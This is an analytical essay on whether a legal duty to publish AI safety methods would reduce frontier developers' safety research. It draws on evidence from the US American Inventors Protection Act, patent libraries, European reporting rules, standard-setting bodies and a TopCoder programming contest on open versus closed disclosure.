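The result has limits. It comes from comparing some large companies with others, so it couldn't reveal a cut that all of them made equally. Companies in slow fields also had their own patents published sooner, so the 4% combines their response to seeing other companies' patents with their response to having their own published. The results for R&D as a share of sales depended on which companies were in the sample. The years around 2000 were also turbulent for telecommunications and computing, although Hegde and colleagues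 found that R&D had been growing at similar rates in the most and least exposed companies before the law.

Free-riding is also harder with patents than it would be with published safety methods, because a company that reads a rival's patent has to buy a licence or do enough research to find another way. The rise in R&D after AIPA may partly reflect spending on inventing around patents, which safety researchers wouldn't have to do.

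Some readers did pay for licenses. Hegde and colleagues cite an earlier study of AIPA that found inventors became about 30 percentage points more likely to license a patent before it was granted. Early publication let buyers find sellers sooner.

The number of patents also rose. Compared with Europe, monthly US applications were 11.9% higher after AIPA, and successful applications were 7.9% higher. Elsewhere in the same working paper, Hegde and colleagues put the overall increase at 6.2%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The average patent may have become less important. Inventors became gradually less likely to pay to renew their patents, and the patents drew on a narrower range of earlier technology. Hegde and colleagues interpret this as a move towards smaller inventive steps.

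Smaller steps could be good or bad for safety research. If a published filter blocks most dangerous requests, ten teams that each fix one of its weaknesses might be more useful than ten attempts to build a new filter. But if the whole approach will fail against more capable models, those ten fixes will help very little. The 12% increase in overlap between a patent and typical later patents in its field is similarly ambiguous, since inventors may have been combining ideas more widely or concentrating on the same ones.

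### Fewer duplicated inventions

On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office within hours of each other. Economists often use the story to illustrate how secrecy leads rivals to spend money on the same invention when only one can own it.

*Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the American Inventors Protection Act (AIPA) made inventors less likely to duplicate each other's work. It used the decisions of patent examiners, who reject a claim if an earlier patent already covers it or makes it obvious, and name that patent in the rejection. Each such rejection shows that a later inventor tried to claim something too close to an earlier invention. If early publication helps inventors avoid duplication, examiners should cite a patent filed after AIPA in fewer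 rejections than one filed before it.

Lück and colleagues used three designs to test whether earlier publication reduced duplicated claims. Their preferred design compared US patents filed in the month before the rule took effect with those filed in the month after. They also compared American patents with their European twins, and patents filed only in the United States with those that had foreign equivalents. Across the three designs, they report that duplicated claims fell by 2.9% to 14.3%. In the strictest version of the one-month comparison, the fall was 9.9% in the United States and 5.4% in Europe.

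The one-month comparison could mislead if companies had rushed to file before the deadline, and a few seem to have done so. Nintendo, for example, filed 29 of its 33 applications from those two months on the last day before the change. Removing that day from the data didn't alter the results. As a further check, Lück and colleagues matched patents whose owners had opted out of publication with similar older patents, and found no significant change in rejections.

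Hegde and colleagues' results on overlap suggest the same thing less directly. The most similar patents became 2.1% less similar after AIPA, measured by the technical categories that patent offices assign, but this reduction disappeared when Hegde and colleagues compared the patents' wording instead. Lück and colleagues' measure is more convincing because an examiner has looked at two particular inventions and decided that they overlap.

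But even an examiner sees only the application. After reading a rival's patent, a company might abandon a duplicate project and save its whole cost, or it might finish the project and then leave the overlapping claim out of its application, which saves only some legal fees. The number of rejections would fall equally in both cases.

Lück and colleagues give a very wide range for the savings. Even if AIPA changed nothing about research, it saved inventors, lawyers and examiners millions of hours over nine years. If companies redirected 5% to 10% of their R&D to new projects, the savings would be worth billions of dollars a year, although Lück and colleagues say the actual figure is surely lower. They saw no drop in R&D spending or in the number of patents, so companies don't appear to have responded by doing less R&D.

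### Patent libraries and wartime secrecy

A patent combines a description that others can learn from with a right to stop them from using the invention. AIPA let people read the description earlier, but it also started the right to royalties earlier, so studies of the law capture both changes. Two other episodes in American history separate access to the description from ownership of the invention, each in a different way.

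Before the internet, anyone who wanted to read US patents had to visit the patent office's headquarters near Washington or one of the libraries that held copies. The office opened more of these libraries from 1975. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the economists Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger explain that these openings are useful for studying disclosure because a new library made patents easier to read in one city without changing anybody's exclusive rights.

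Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared places where a patent library opened with similar places where none did. Local patenting rose by 8% to 20% after the opening. Inventors near the new libraries also used more ideas from outside their region, and the effects were largest in technologies where patents are more informative. There would be no obvious reason for either pattern if the libraries had only made it easier to fill in a patent application.

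In the 2018 working paper on the same libraries, Furman and colleagues report that the advantage disappeared once the internet arrived, presumably because people could then read patents from anywhere. New libraries were also associated with more new businesses and jobs in the area. The people who read patents there seem to have used what they learned to do more work of their own. Many of them had previously had almost no access to patents, which makes them more like AI researchers outside the leading companies than like rival frontier developers.

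The second episode involved compulsory secrecy rather than earlier publication. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered the inventors behind more than 11,000 applications to keep them secret, and it lifted most of the orders when the war ended. Gross studies the effects in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, and Lück and colleagues summarize an earlier version of his research as finding that the secrecy delayed citations, at least temporarily.

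One would expect a temporary delay if inventors eventually catch up after a secret comes out. Such a delay might be tolerable in most technologies, but it would be more serious for AI safety, where a method that arrives two years late may have been designed for models that nobody uses any more. The wartime evidence calls for caution because the secret inventions were mostly military, and the end of the war changed demand for them just as it made them public.

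### Whether patents teach anything

Many legal scholars doubt that inventors learn much from patents. Benjamin Roin wrote in 2005 that patent disclosures play "an insignificant role in promoting R&D spillovers". If he is right, lawyers may have added most of the extra citations after AIPA, and patent studies provide little evidence about what happens when people publish methods that others can actually use.

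Other inventors may learn little from published patents. Baruffaldi and Simeth explain that a company can patent an invention while keeping the crucial know-how secret, or patent only what competitors could work out by taking the product apart. The legal language can make a description nearly impossible to understand, and the technology may be out of date by the time the patent is published. Some inventors also avoid reading patents because a court can punish them more severely for infringing one they knew about.

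Surveys of researchers suggest the opposite. Hegde and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Lisa Ouellette in which inventors described patents as an important source of technical knowledge. They also cite a 2002 survey by Wesley Cohen and colleagues in which Japanese and American firms reported using patents to learn about their rivals' R&D. Surveys can show that people read patents and think they benefit, but not how much worse their work would have been without them.

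In a column for the economics network CEPR, Hegde and colleagues argue that their results counter the claim that patents reveal nothing useful. I think they are right that patents reveal something useful, because lawyers' citations can't easily explain why companies spent more on R&D, or why libraries helped most in fields with informative patents. But a 15% rise in citations is also compatible with most readers learning very little from most patents.

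The two sides may also be talking about different kinds of information. A patent can reveal how an invention works, but it also reveals that a company is working on a particular problem. Knowing that alone could lead a rival to change direction, even if nobody there understood the technical description. The drop in duplicated claims after AIPA is therefore weak evidence that inventors learn methods from patents.

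If much of the benefit comes from knowing who is working on what, a safety law could provide it by requiring developers to publish only a short list of their safety projects. The list would reveal far less than a full account of each method, so it would weaken developers' incentives less. It might stop three companies from spending a year on the same failed idea, though it wouldn't help an engineer build a filter.

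### When repeating research is worthwhile

Lück and colleagues treat a duplicated patent claim as waste, which is usually reasonable for patents. The second inventor of a telephone spends as much as the first but receives no patent, and the public gains no additional invention. When this kind of duplication falls, society gets the same knowledge for less money, or more knowledge if the companies spend the savings on something new.

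Some safety work is similar. If one developer has already produced a large set of harmless biology questions for training a filter, a second developer gains little by paying experts to write another. It also gains little by rediscovering which training settings make a method stable.

Repeating work is more useful when people need to know whether a result is true. Suppose a team testing a new method for detecting deception in a model has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If a second team tests the method independently with the same chance of error, the chance that both miss the flaw is 4%. If the second team reads the first team's paper and adopts the method without testing it, the chance stays at 20%.

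In a middle case, the second team does its own tests but takes some assumptions from the paper. If it inherits the first team's blind spot half the time, the chance that both miss the flaw is 12%. Publication has made the second check less independent, but the check is still well worth having. Each additional team would add less, so the strongest argument is for one or two good replications of the methods developers rely on when deciding whether to release a model.

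Separate attempts can also protect against a failure nobody has noticed yet, because safeguards that different teams invented in secret are less likely to share a weakness. Patent examiners wouldn't necessarily count such safeguards as duplicates, since two different solutions to one problem can both receive patents. So the fall in rejected claims after AIPA doesn't show that inventors tried fewer approaches.

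However, secrecy is an unreliable way to get useful replication. Two companies that can't see each other's work may happen to run the same test, but they can't compare results or find out why they differ. Deliberate replication needs a published method. If a publication duty did lead companies to skip replication, governments could pay independent researchers to do it, which would cost much less than having every company rediscover every method.

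## Whether compulsory disclosure discourages the firms that must disclose

After AIPA made US patent applications public sooner, companies in the fields most affected seem to have done more research. But the objection to mandatory publication has a third premise, that companies invest less in research they have to publish. This is hard to test with patents because most companies that read them also file them, so AIPA helped companies by showing them others' applications sooner but also exposed their own.

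### Separating readers from publishers

Kim (2019), in *Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation*, found evidence that AIPA encouraged companies to innovate by giving them access to the science in other companies' patents, but also discouraged them by raising the risk that their own patents would reveal their business strategies. In a joint 2021 article, Kim and Kristen Valentine also reported that innovation rose at companies whose rivals revealed more and fell at companies whose own work reached competitors.

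The second result directly supports the third premise. These companies innovated less even though they could still get exclusive rights to whatever they disclosed.

To separate the two effects, researchers need to know how much sooner a company's own patents became public and how much sooner its rivals' patents did. These can differ a lot. For example, a small chip designer might file only in the United States, where its patents take four years to come out, while its larger rivals also file in Europe, where applications are published after 18 months. Under AIPA, the small company's work becomes public two and a half years sooner, but the company learns little about its rivals that it couldn't already have found in the European files. The rivals see the small company's work much sooner, while their own becomes public little or no sooner than before.

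Comparing many such companies can show that publishing harms companies and reading helps them, but it can't easily show which effect is larger overall. If AIPA made every company slightly less willing to do research, that change would appear in all the groups and cancel out of the comparison. The overall effect also depends on whether the companies that gained were bigger spenders than the ones that lost.

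### Why two studies of the same law disagree

In the doctoral dissertation *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?*, Valentine (2019) looked at research spending over the five years before and after AIPA. For each company that patented regularly, Valentine found when each invention was first published by any patent office in the world. Some companies' inventions had stayed unpublished for more than 18 months on average, so they lost some secrecy under AIPA. The other companies' inventions were already being published within 18 months.

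The companies that lost secrecy cut their R&D intensity (research spending relative to company size) by 10% to 13% compared with the others. Companies whose disclosures AIPA sped up more made larger cuts. This seems to contradict Hegde and colleagues, who found that more exposed companies spent about 4% more on research.

| | Hegde and colleagues | Valentine |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as exposure | The usual US grant delay in the fields where a company patents | How long the company's own inventions had stayed unpublished anywhere |
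| Less exposed companies | Those in faster fields, or with no patents | Those whose inventions already came out within 18 months |
| Years covered | 1998 to 2003 | Five years before and after the law |
| Change at more exposed companies | 4% more research spending per 1.4 years of faster publication | 10% to 13% lower R&D intensity |

The two studies can both be right, because they measure exposure differently. A company that worked in a slow field and had always filed in Europe is highly exposed by Hegde and colleagues' measure but unexposed by Valentine's. It lost little, because its own inventions were already public, but it could now read the patents of rivals that filed only in the United States years earlier than before.

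In Valentine's comparison, both groups could read the newly published patents. The result held when Valentine allowed for separate trends in each patent class, which in effect compares companies that had similar new material to read. Most of the benefit of reading others' patents should then cancel out, leaving the harm from having their own patents read. On this interpretation, AIPA did discourage the companies that had to publish, but for many companies, what they learned from others' patents outweighed that effect.

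Company size may explain some of the remaining difference. The 4% estimate comes from companies with annual sales above $50 million. Valentine found no change in R&D intensity among the largest quarter of companies, so the cut came from smaller ones. The largest companies also gained market share and earned more from their research after AIPA, while smaller ones lost market share.

Rivals' patents probably didn't cause the cut in spending by letting companies work more cheaply. Valentine found that companies got the same or less from each dollar of research, depending on the measure.

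A more serious worry is that the dot-com crash might explain Valentine's result. But the result held when high-technology companies were excluded, and the same test showed no effect for an invented law in 1991, when there was also a downturn. The companies that cut research also didn't cut their spending on rent, though one would expect them to if they were just short of money. However, companies partly choose how long their inventions stay unpublished, and secretive companies may differ from others in ways that matched comparisons miss.

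### Companies that must publish their accounts

Disclosure can discourage innovation even when it contains no technical information. A company's accounts, for example, can show competitors which of its markets are profitable.

In *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019) studied European rules that make limited-liability companies publish their financial statements, along with a report on subjects such as R&D and strategy. Countries can let smaller private companies publish much less, and each country sets its own size limit. A limit based on assets exempts fewer companies in an industry that needs a lot of machinery, for example, than in one that doesn't.

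Breuer and colleagues calculated what share of each industry would have to report if every country had the same mix of large and small companies. The share depends only on each country's size limits for reporting and each industry's typical company sizes, so a boom that made one country's companies grow wouldn't distort it. They then compared these shares with companies' answers to a confidential innovation survey in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018.

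When reporting rules covered an additional 10% of an industry's companies, the share of companies that innovated fell by 5% of its average, for example from 40% to 38%. The average company also spent less on innovation, but the industry's total spending did not fall, because increases at a few mostly larger companies made up for cuts at many smaller ones. The companies that had to report innovated less, while their competitors, suppliers and customers innovated more.

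Germany provides a second test because it didn't enforce its reporting rules until 2007. Breuer and colleagues followed more than 20,000 German companies from 2002 to 2013 and compared local markets where enforcement affected many companies with markets where it affected few. Here, total innovation spending fell too. The drop came mostly from niche markets with only one or two companies, where hardly anyone nearby could learn from the accounts.

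Companies that had to report developed fewer innovations of their own, while the number of imitations didn't fall. They also had lower profit margins and sold less of the products they were first to bring to market. They found it easier to raise money, but not by enough to reverse the decline in innovation.

The largest European companies had to publish full accounts in every country, so differences between countries mostly affected smaller companies, and larger ones were able to make up for the smaller ones' cuts. California and New York instead put the heaviest duties on the largest AI developers. If those developers cut their safety research, universities, nonprofits and smaller companies would have to replace it with much less money and computing power.

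The burden of complying with rules can also reduce innovation. *The Innovation and Reporting Consequences of Financial Regulation for Young Life-Cycle Firms* (Allen, Lewis-Western and Valentine, 2022) found that financial regulation diverted young companies' scarce resources and imposed a culture that didn't suit exploratory work. Those companies innovated less, and their patents became less varied. A duty to publish safety methods could have similar effects at a young AI company if researchers had to clear every experiment with a compliance department.

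### More cooperation, but fewer breakthroughs

Publishing doesn't always make a company less profitable. *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* (Boot and Vladimirov, 2024) argues that rivals who can see each other's patent applications find it easier to avoid direct competition. If two companies can see that they are improving different features, each can keep to its own and charge more, without any agreement between them.

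These higher profits make a company less eager to invent something that would replace its existing technology, so it invests less in breakthrough projects and abandons them more readily. Its researchers expect this, so they have less reason to work hard on such projects.

In Boot and Vladimirov's model, companies with a moderate chance of a breakthrough patent less and keep more of their work secret to avoid discouraging their researchers. Companies with very good or very poor chances usually get clear signs about whether to continue, so giving up secrecy discourages their researchers less.

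To test the theory, Boot and Vladimirov counted how often companies' annual reports discussed cooperation, competition, trade secrets and patents. After AIPA, the companies it affected most discussed cooperation more and charged higher markups. The share of patents that merely improved existing technology rose substantially. As the model predicted, companies with moderate prospects patented less and relied more on secrecy, while the others patented more.

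Word counts measure cooperation only indirectly, so Boot and Vladimirov checked them using regions that lost antitrust supervision when the US Department of Justice closed four of its seven regional offices in 2013. Companies there also began to discuss cooperation more, which suggests that the word counts reflect actual cooperation.

If AI developers responded in the same way, they might spend the same total on safety but put more of it into improving filters that everyone already uses and less into methods that could make those filters obsolete. Some companies used secrecy to protect ambitious projects after AIPA, but a strict publication duty would prevent AI developers from doing so.

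Patent counts can also be misleading, because they can rise while companies innovate less. According to a VoxEU column on the European accounting rules, disclosure makes secrecy less effective, so companies turn to patents instead.

Azinovic-Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Patenting Under Financial Disclosure Mandates*, found this kind of defensive patenting after US regulators announced that listed companies would have to break down their revenue in more detail. Affected companies filed more patents, but later patents cited the new ones less often. Research spending didn't change significantly. The increase in patent filings was smaller at companies that already relied on trade secrets and larger at companies that had previously disclosed little.

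Azinovic-Yang and colleagues expect companies to change how they protect their inventions before they change how much research they do, because changing protection is quicker and cheaper. Bigger or longer-lasting disclosure requirements might eventually reduce research as well. So if AI developers kept their safety budgets steady in the first year of a publication duty, that wouldn't show they would do so over five years.

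### How companies soften a disclosure rule

AIPA let applicants opt out of early publication. Few did so overall, but according to Hegde and colleagues, the share was as high as 25% for some electric circuits and almost zero for metal chain-making. Companies with the most to lose could often avoid the rule, so the measured cuts in research may be smaller than those a rule without exceptions would cause.

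Companies can also publish the required document but make it less revealing. Kim analyzed the text of patents and found that companies with the most to lose from disclosure changed their wording to obscure information about their business. In their article, Kim and Valentine found that such tactics didn't fully protect companies from the harm from disclosure.

Vague documents protect the publisher but are less useful to readers. Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Patent Disclosure Quality on Innovation*, used the fact that some patent examiners are much more lenient than others about how well an applicant must explain an invention, and that applicants can't normally choose their examiner. Lenient examiners granted patents that had worse explanations and led to significantly less follow-on innovation. The benefits of an AI publication duty could likewise depend on how strict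 officials were about vague descriptions and redactions, even under the same statute.

Valentine found that companies of all sizes asked the US patent office to publish more of their applications early, perhaps to attract buyers for licenses. Smaller companies also filed more patents abroad, because they had less secrecy to lose by doing so if the United States was going to publish their inventions anyway.

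Other companies publish to deter rivals. *Deterrent Disclosure* (Glaeser and Landsman, 2019) found that patent applicants in more competitive industries were more likely to voluntarily speed up publication, which fits the theory that they want competitors to see how far ahead they are.

Publishing a method can also stop rivals from patenting it, since nobody can patent what is already public. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* reports that companies short of money published more scientific papers for this purpose after the Leahy-Smith America Invents Act, a reform of US patent law.

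AI developers might have similar reasons to publish some safety methods even if no law required it. They would lose nothing by having to publish those methods, but a legal duty would take away their choice of which methods to publish and when.

### The investors who follow patent disclosures

Disclosure could also affect research by changing who owns a company. *When patent disclosure attracts the wrong crowd* (2026), from the business school IESE, summarizes research by David Wehrheim, Ivan Blanco and Sergio García on how investors reacted to AIPA. They used 13,178 quarterly observations of 1,916 companies that did R&D between 1999 and 2002.

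The companies most affected by AIPA attracted more short-term investors before their patent applications became public. These investors looked for early signs of an invention, such as increased hiring, and bought shares hoping to sell them at a profit once the news came out. Long-term investors didn't change their holdings. Companies with complex research usually want patient shareholders, so IESE warns that the change could pressure them to produce quick results.

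An earlier paper by the same three researchers is more favorable. Blanco, García and Wehrheim (2021), in *Mandated disclosure, institutional investors and stock price informativeness*, found that institutions such as investment funds bought more shares in industries where patents took longer to be granted, and that share prices in those industries reflected more information about individual companies. They argued that investors were drawn to these companies because the prospect of disclosure would discipline managers and make them easier to monitor.

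Disclosure might even protect research from short-term pressure. *The Mitigating Effect of Pending Patent Disclosure on Myopic R&D Underinvestment* (Chen and He, 2021) explains that investors who know little about what research will achieve tend to focus on current earnings, which gives managers a reason to cut research to make those earnings look better. Investors who can read a company's patent applications may be more patient.

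These effects would probably be weaker for AI safety. An investor would learn much less about a company's future sales from a better test for dangerous biology knowledge than from a new drug patent. Investors would have more reason to take an interest in safety methods that also made a product more useful.

### How large a cut would cancel the gain

The American Inventors Protection Act (AIPA) applied to almost everyone who sought a US patent. A law on frontier AI safety might bind only five or ten companies, while anyone could read what they published. Those companies could therefore cut their safety research quite a lot before readers knew less than they would have without the law.

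If a disclosure duty raises the share of a lab's research that others can use from 0.2 to 0.8, as in the two-lab model, the publishers could cut their research by up to 75% without leaving an outsider who does no research worse off, since 0.8 of a quarter equals 0.2 of the whole.

Publishers break even at a smaller cut because they also lose some of their own findings. With five equal publishers, each can use 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 labs' worth of research before the duty and 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2 after it, if nobody cuts back. A 57% cut by all five would bring this back to 1.8. The table also covers the case where companies explain so little that the usable share rises only to 0.3.

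| Reader | Cut that cancels the gain if the share rises to 0.8 | Cut that cancels the gain if the share rises to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who does no research | 75% | 33% |
| One of ten publishers | 66% | 24% |
| One of five publishers | 57% | 18% |
| One of two publishers | 33% | 8% |

The 13% cut at the top of Valentine's range is smaller than every figure in the table except the last. But those companies could still patent their inventions, and AI developers might cut more if rivals could use their methods for free. In *(When) Does Patent Protection Spur Cumulative Research Within Firms?*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2021) found that companies did less follow-on research when a patent gave them less protection. They studied listed companies from 1990 to 2015 and measured follow-on research by how often a company cited its own related scientific articles.

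Suppose AI developers cut their research by 39%, three times Valentine's upper estimate. If the usable share rose to 0.8, outsiders would still have more than twice as much knowledge as before, and each of five publishers would have 42% more. With only two publishers, each would have about 8% less. The case for a duty to publish is therefore weaker if only two companies do most of the important safety research, even if the law also binds several others.

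These figures assume that outsiders can use as much of a method as rival developers can. If outsiders lacked the skill or computing power to use more than 0.4 of it, a 50% cut would cancel their gain. The figures also count every finding equally, but a developer might stop work on its unreleased models, which nobody outside could continue, and keep publishing small improvements to its filters.

Publishers' cuts matter more if progress is measured by research effort. If publishers spent 13% less and readers spent 4% more, the total would fall unless readers had been spending more than three times as much as publishers. That could easily be true of patents, where thousands of companies can read about one company's invention. It is less likely for safety research on frontier models, because few outsiders have the models or the money to do it.

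Other pressures would limit how much safety work developers cut. California can fine a company for breaking the commitments in its safety framework, and Illinois will require yearly audits, so developers can't simply stop testing their models. But these laws protect routine safety work more than the search for new methods, because a developer that has promised to use good filters can keep its promise with filters that a rival invented.

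Fear of accidents gives developers a reason to look for new safety methods, especially for dangers that existing methods can't handle, because they have no solution to copy. But a developer may still wait for a rival to find one if it expects the rival to publish it soon afterwards.

Researchers who want to publish could also make cuts less likely, because a company that closed its safety team might lose people it needed for other work. Boot and Vladimirov's argument about motivation suggests that researchers might also work harder if they knew the public would see their results even if managers abandoned the project. But a company that already lets its safety researchers publish would gain little from this.

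A legislature could reduce the disincentive by letting developers wait before they publish. Valentine found that companies whose disclosures AIPA sped up less made smaller cuts, which suggests that a delay would help. The right delay would depend on the method. After a year, a general way of training models to refuse dangerous requests would be only slightly less useful to readers, but a test designed for one generation of models would be much less useful.

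## Disclosure in standard-setting, and whether shared methods narrow research

Phones and laptops from different makers can join the same Wi-Fi network because the makers follow a common specification. Companies write these specifications together in standard-setting organizations such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which is responsible for Wi-Fi, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains internet protocols. Most of these organizations expect members to disclose relevant patents to their competitors. Members also eventually settle on one design, so standard-setting offers a way to examine the other half of the second premise, that people who read a published method stop looking for different ones.

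### What a company tells a standards body

Disclosure is usually a letter or email in which a company states that it owns, or may own, a patent relevant to a proposed standard. It also promises to license the patent, most often on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. These terms are meant to stop the owner from charging far more than the technology is worth, though lawyers argue about what they require.

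The rule exists to stop a company from keeping quiet about a patent until other companies have built products around the standard, then demanding much more than it could have charged while the committee was still free to choose another design. US regulators accused the memory-chip designer Rambus of doing this.

A company's letter to a standards body connects its patent to the standard, but the body doesn't ask the company to explain unpublished techniques. The patent office publishes the description of the patented invention. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to announce that it had a method for detecting deception in models and would license it at a reasonable price. Rivals would learn that the problem can be solved and who could license them the method, but they would still have to buy it or work it out themselves.

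The finished specification is more like a published safety method, since engineers can build from it. But companies offer their technology for a standard by choice, and many earn royalties if the committee accepts it. IBM spent an estimated $500 million on standards work in 2005, about 8.5% of its research budget. It presumably expected a return, which a duty to give away safety methods wouldn't provide. The experience of standards bodies is therefore not evidence of whether unpaid publication discourages research, but it can show what happens to a technology once an industry agrees on it, and how companies respond to stricter and looser disclosure rules.

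### Picking good technology and making it matter

Rysman and Simcoe (2008), in *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard Setting Organizations*, counted how often later patents cited 724 US patents that companies had disclosed to four large standards bodies. Even before disclosure, these patents received about twice as many citations as an average patent of the same age in the same field. After disclosure, their citations rose by another 19% to 47%.

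The first difference reflects selection, because companies and committees pick technologies that are already important. To estimate what disclosure added, Rysman and Simcoe compared each patent's citations before and after the letter. Patents were at different ages when companies disclosed them, so those disclosed late could show how citations normally change as a patent ages.

The 19% figure comes from the simplest comparison. But citations started rising about two years before the letter, perhaps because committee members already knew which technologies were under discussion. Excluding those two years raises the estimate to 47%. In a separate comparison with ordinary patents, selection explained about 80% of the difference in citations and disclosure about 20%.

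Rysman and Simcoe are cautious about calling the 20% an effect of the standard. They couldn't see which patents ended up in a standard, and a committee may take up a technology just as it becomes useful, in which case citations would have risen anyway. Still, companies disclose patents, on average, more than a year after the patent office grants them, so most readers could already have found out how the technology worked. The extra citations probably came from the industry's interest in it.

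For AI safety, this suggests that publishing a method and getting people to use it are separate tasks. A law could make hundreds of methods public without helping a small developer decide which to adopt. An expert committee that tested the methods and recommended a few might make those few much more influential, but it would also encourage everyone to use the same ones.

### Naming patents or making a blanket statement

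Some companies list the patents they are disclosing to a standards body, while others make a blanket disclosure, which states only that they own relevant patents. In *Patent Disclosures and Standard-Setting*, Lerner, Tabakovic and Tirole (2016) examined 10,258 disclosures that 533 organizations made to seven standards bodies, and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about how companies choose between the two.

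Companies that planned to earn royalties often named their patents, because they already knew which ones mattered and a specific disclosure looks better in court. Others wanted to avoid searching for relevant patents, which can take thousands of hours of lawyers' time. Lerner and colleagues found that companies were more likely to name their higher-quality patents, and that large companies selling finished products were less likely to name theirs.

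Bekkers, Catalini and colleagues (2023), in *Disclosure rules and declared essential patents*, found that 52% of 4,910 declarations to thirteen standards bodies were blanket disclosures, which don't name specific patents. The share depended heavily on each body's rules. At the US Telecommunications Industry Association, which allows blanket disclosure, it was 91%. At the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which develops mobile phone standards and requires companies to name their patents, it was 10%.

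Both studies found that many companies choose vaguer disclosure when they can, but the findings differ on which companies prefer it. Bekkers and colleagues found that companies licensing technology or making components were 6 to 8 percentage points more likely to use blanket disclosure than companies selling finished products. The studies used different samples and classified companies differently, and neither can establish which AI developers would disclose least.

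Forcing companies to be specific creates a different problem, which is that they also list patents that aren't essential to following the standard. The average declaration at ETSI lists 39 patents or applications, about four times as many as at any other body in the study. A company that leaves out an essential patent may lose the right to enforce it, but it faces no penalty for including one that barely matters. Earlier research suggests that only 20% to 40% of the patents disclosed to ETSI are essential.

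This padding is visible in citation counts. Bekkers and colleagues matched each disclosed patent with an undisclosed one that had received the same number of citations beforehand. After disclosure, the disclosed patents gained 0.17 citations a year relative to their matches, or about 5%. Excluding ETSI, the gain was 0.65 citations a year, or about 21%. At ETSI, the disclosed patents fell behind their matches, probably because so many of them proved irrelevant to the standard.

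A publication duty that penalized omissions but not padding could have the same result. A developer could comply fully by publishing 200 technical notes, of which only 40 were useful. A university team might struggle to find those 40, while the developer's main rivals would have the resources to read everything.

Companies offered their technology free of charge in only 9% of the declarations, although the share was 37% at the IETF, where many working groups prefer free standards. Companies that made a free offer cited their own disclosed patents more often in later inventions than companies that reserved the right to charge. Bekkers and colleagues suspect that firms are more willing to give technology away when they own other technology that builds on the standard. An AI developer might similarly be willing to publish a safety method that made customers more comfortable buying its products,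 but much less willing if the method was itself the selling point.

### A contest with open and closed groups

A single Wi-Fi standard is valuable because devices have to work together. Two companies' safeguards don't have to be compatible, so companies have less reason to use the same one. A published method could also draw researchers away from a better idea that nobody has tried. Rysman and Simcoe couldn't measure this loss because they had no way to follow the designs that committees rejected.

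Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, studied disclosure with an experiment. They recruited 733 programmers through TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests, and gave them two weeks to solve a problem from Harvard Medical School. The task was to write a program that identified the gene segments making up a large number of genetic sequences. An automatic system scored each submission for speed and accuracy.

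Boudreau and Lakhani divided the programmers at random into three groups of equal size and similar skill. In the closed group, people could see each other's scores but not their code. In the open group, everyone could read all code as soon as it was submitted. The third group was closed for the first week and open for the second.

Each group competed for $1,000 a week. In the closed group, all of it went to the five top scorers. In the open group, half went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

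| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score that a tenth of participants beat | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Fewer people took part in the open group than in the closed group, and those who did made about three submissions each, compared with seven. They also reported working fewer hours, an average of 10 instead of 14. Nearly all of them read other people's code, and those who did looked at 34 submissions on average.

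Three experts recorded which of ten basic techniques each program used and counted each combination as a separate approach. The open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the closed group and concentrated more on its most popular ones. Its submissions were about as concentrated as an even split across seven approaches, compared with ten for the closed group.

Yet the open group produced by far the best program. Its members found a promising approach early and improved on each other's versions, while many people in the closed group spent their time on approaches that didn't work well. The benefit went mainly to the strongest competitors, since the open group's median score was slightly lower than the closed group's.

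So both parts of the second premise were true in this contest, but openness still produced the best program. A safety researcher who only counted submissions or approaches would have missed this benefit and concluded that disclosure had done harm.

### How far the contest applies to safety research

The contest had only one group of each kind, so luck could explain part of the result. For example, one programmer in the open group posting an excellent solution on the first day would have raised the whole group's scores. Luck is a less likely explanation because the third group fell between the other two in participation, submissions, approaches and best score.

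Some of the variety may have been lost because the open group made fewer attempts. It tried 19 approaches in 99 submissions, more per submission than the closed group. Boudreau and Lakhani accept that lower effort probably played a part, but they point out that each participant in the open group also tried slightly fewer approaches, and that every submission used an approach with above-average potential. The second point is weaker than it sounds because they judged an approach's potential by the best score anyone reached with it, and the open group's own improvements raised those scores.

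The biggest difference from AI safety is the scoring. A programmer could submit an idea and learn almost immediately how good it was, and the score measured exactly what the organizers wanted, so copying the leader made sense. Nobody can score a method for controlling future superhuman models in this way. A method might do well on every available test but fail when models become more capable, and by then most researchers might have spent years improving it.

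Innovation Growth Lab, which summarizes research on innovation policy, draws a similar distinction from the experiment. It suggests sharing work in progress if an effective solution already exists, and otherwise waiting until the work is finished, so that people try a wider range of ideas. By that reasoning, developers should share improvements to their filters quickly, because a filter that blocks more dangerous requests in realistic tests is probably better. Early sharing would be riskier for research on how to tell whether a model has hidden goals, because nobody knows which approach will work.

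Convergence can go well when it follows a comparison of real alternatives. Aircraft designers tried at least four kinds of landing gear in parallel before settling on the retractable kind, which engineers have been refining ever since. A publication duty could prevent such a comparison if it made the first workable safeguard so easy to copy that nobody developed others.

The group that opened after a week tried 25 approaches, nearly as many as the closed group, and its best score was 12 points higher. Delaying publication might be a similar compromise, letting several teams develop their own ideas before they read each other's. But a delay long enough to protect variety would also leave other developers without a useful safeguard in the meantime.

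People in the open group worked less even though they could earn half the prize money by writing code that others used. AI developers would receive nothing when a rival used a published method, so their effort might fall further. In the Human Genome Project, laboratories received stable, guaranteed funding in return for agreeing to release gene sequences within 24 hours of finding them. A government could offer AI developers similar funding for safety research if they publish the results immediately.

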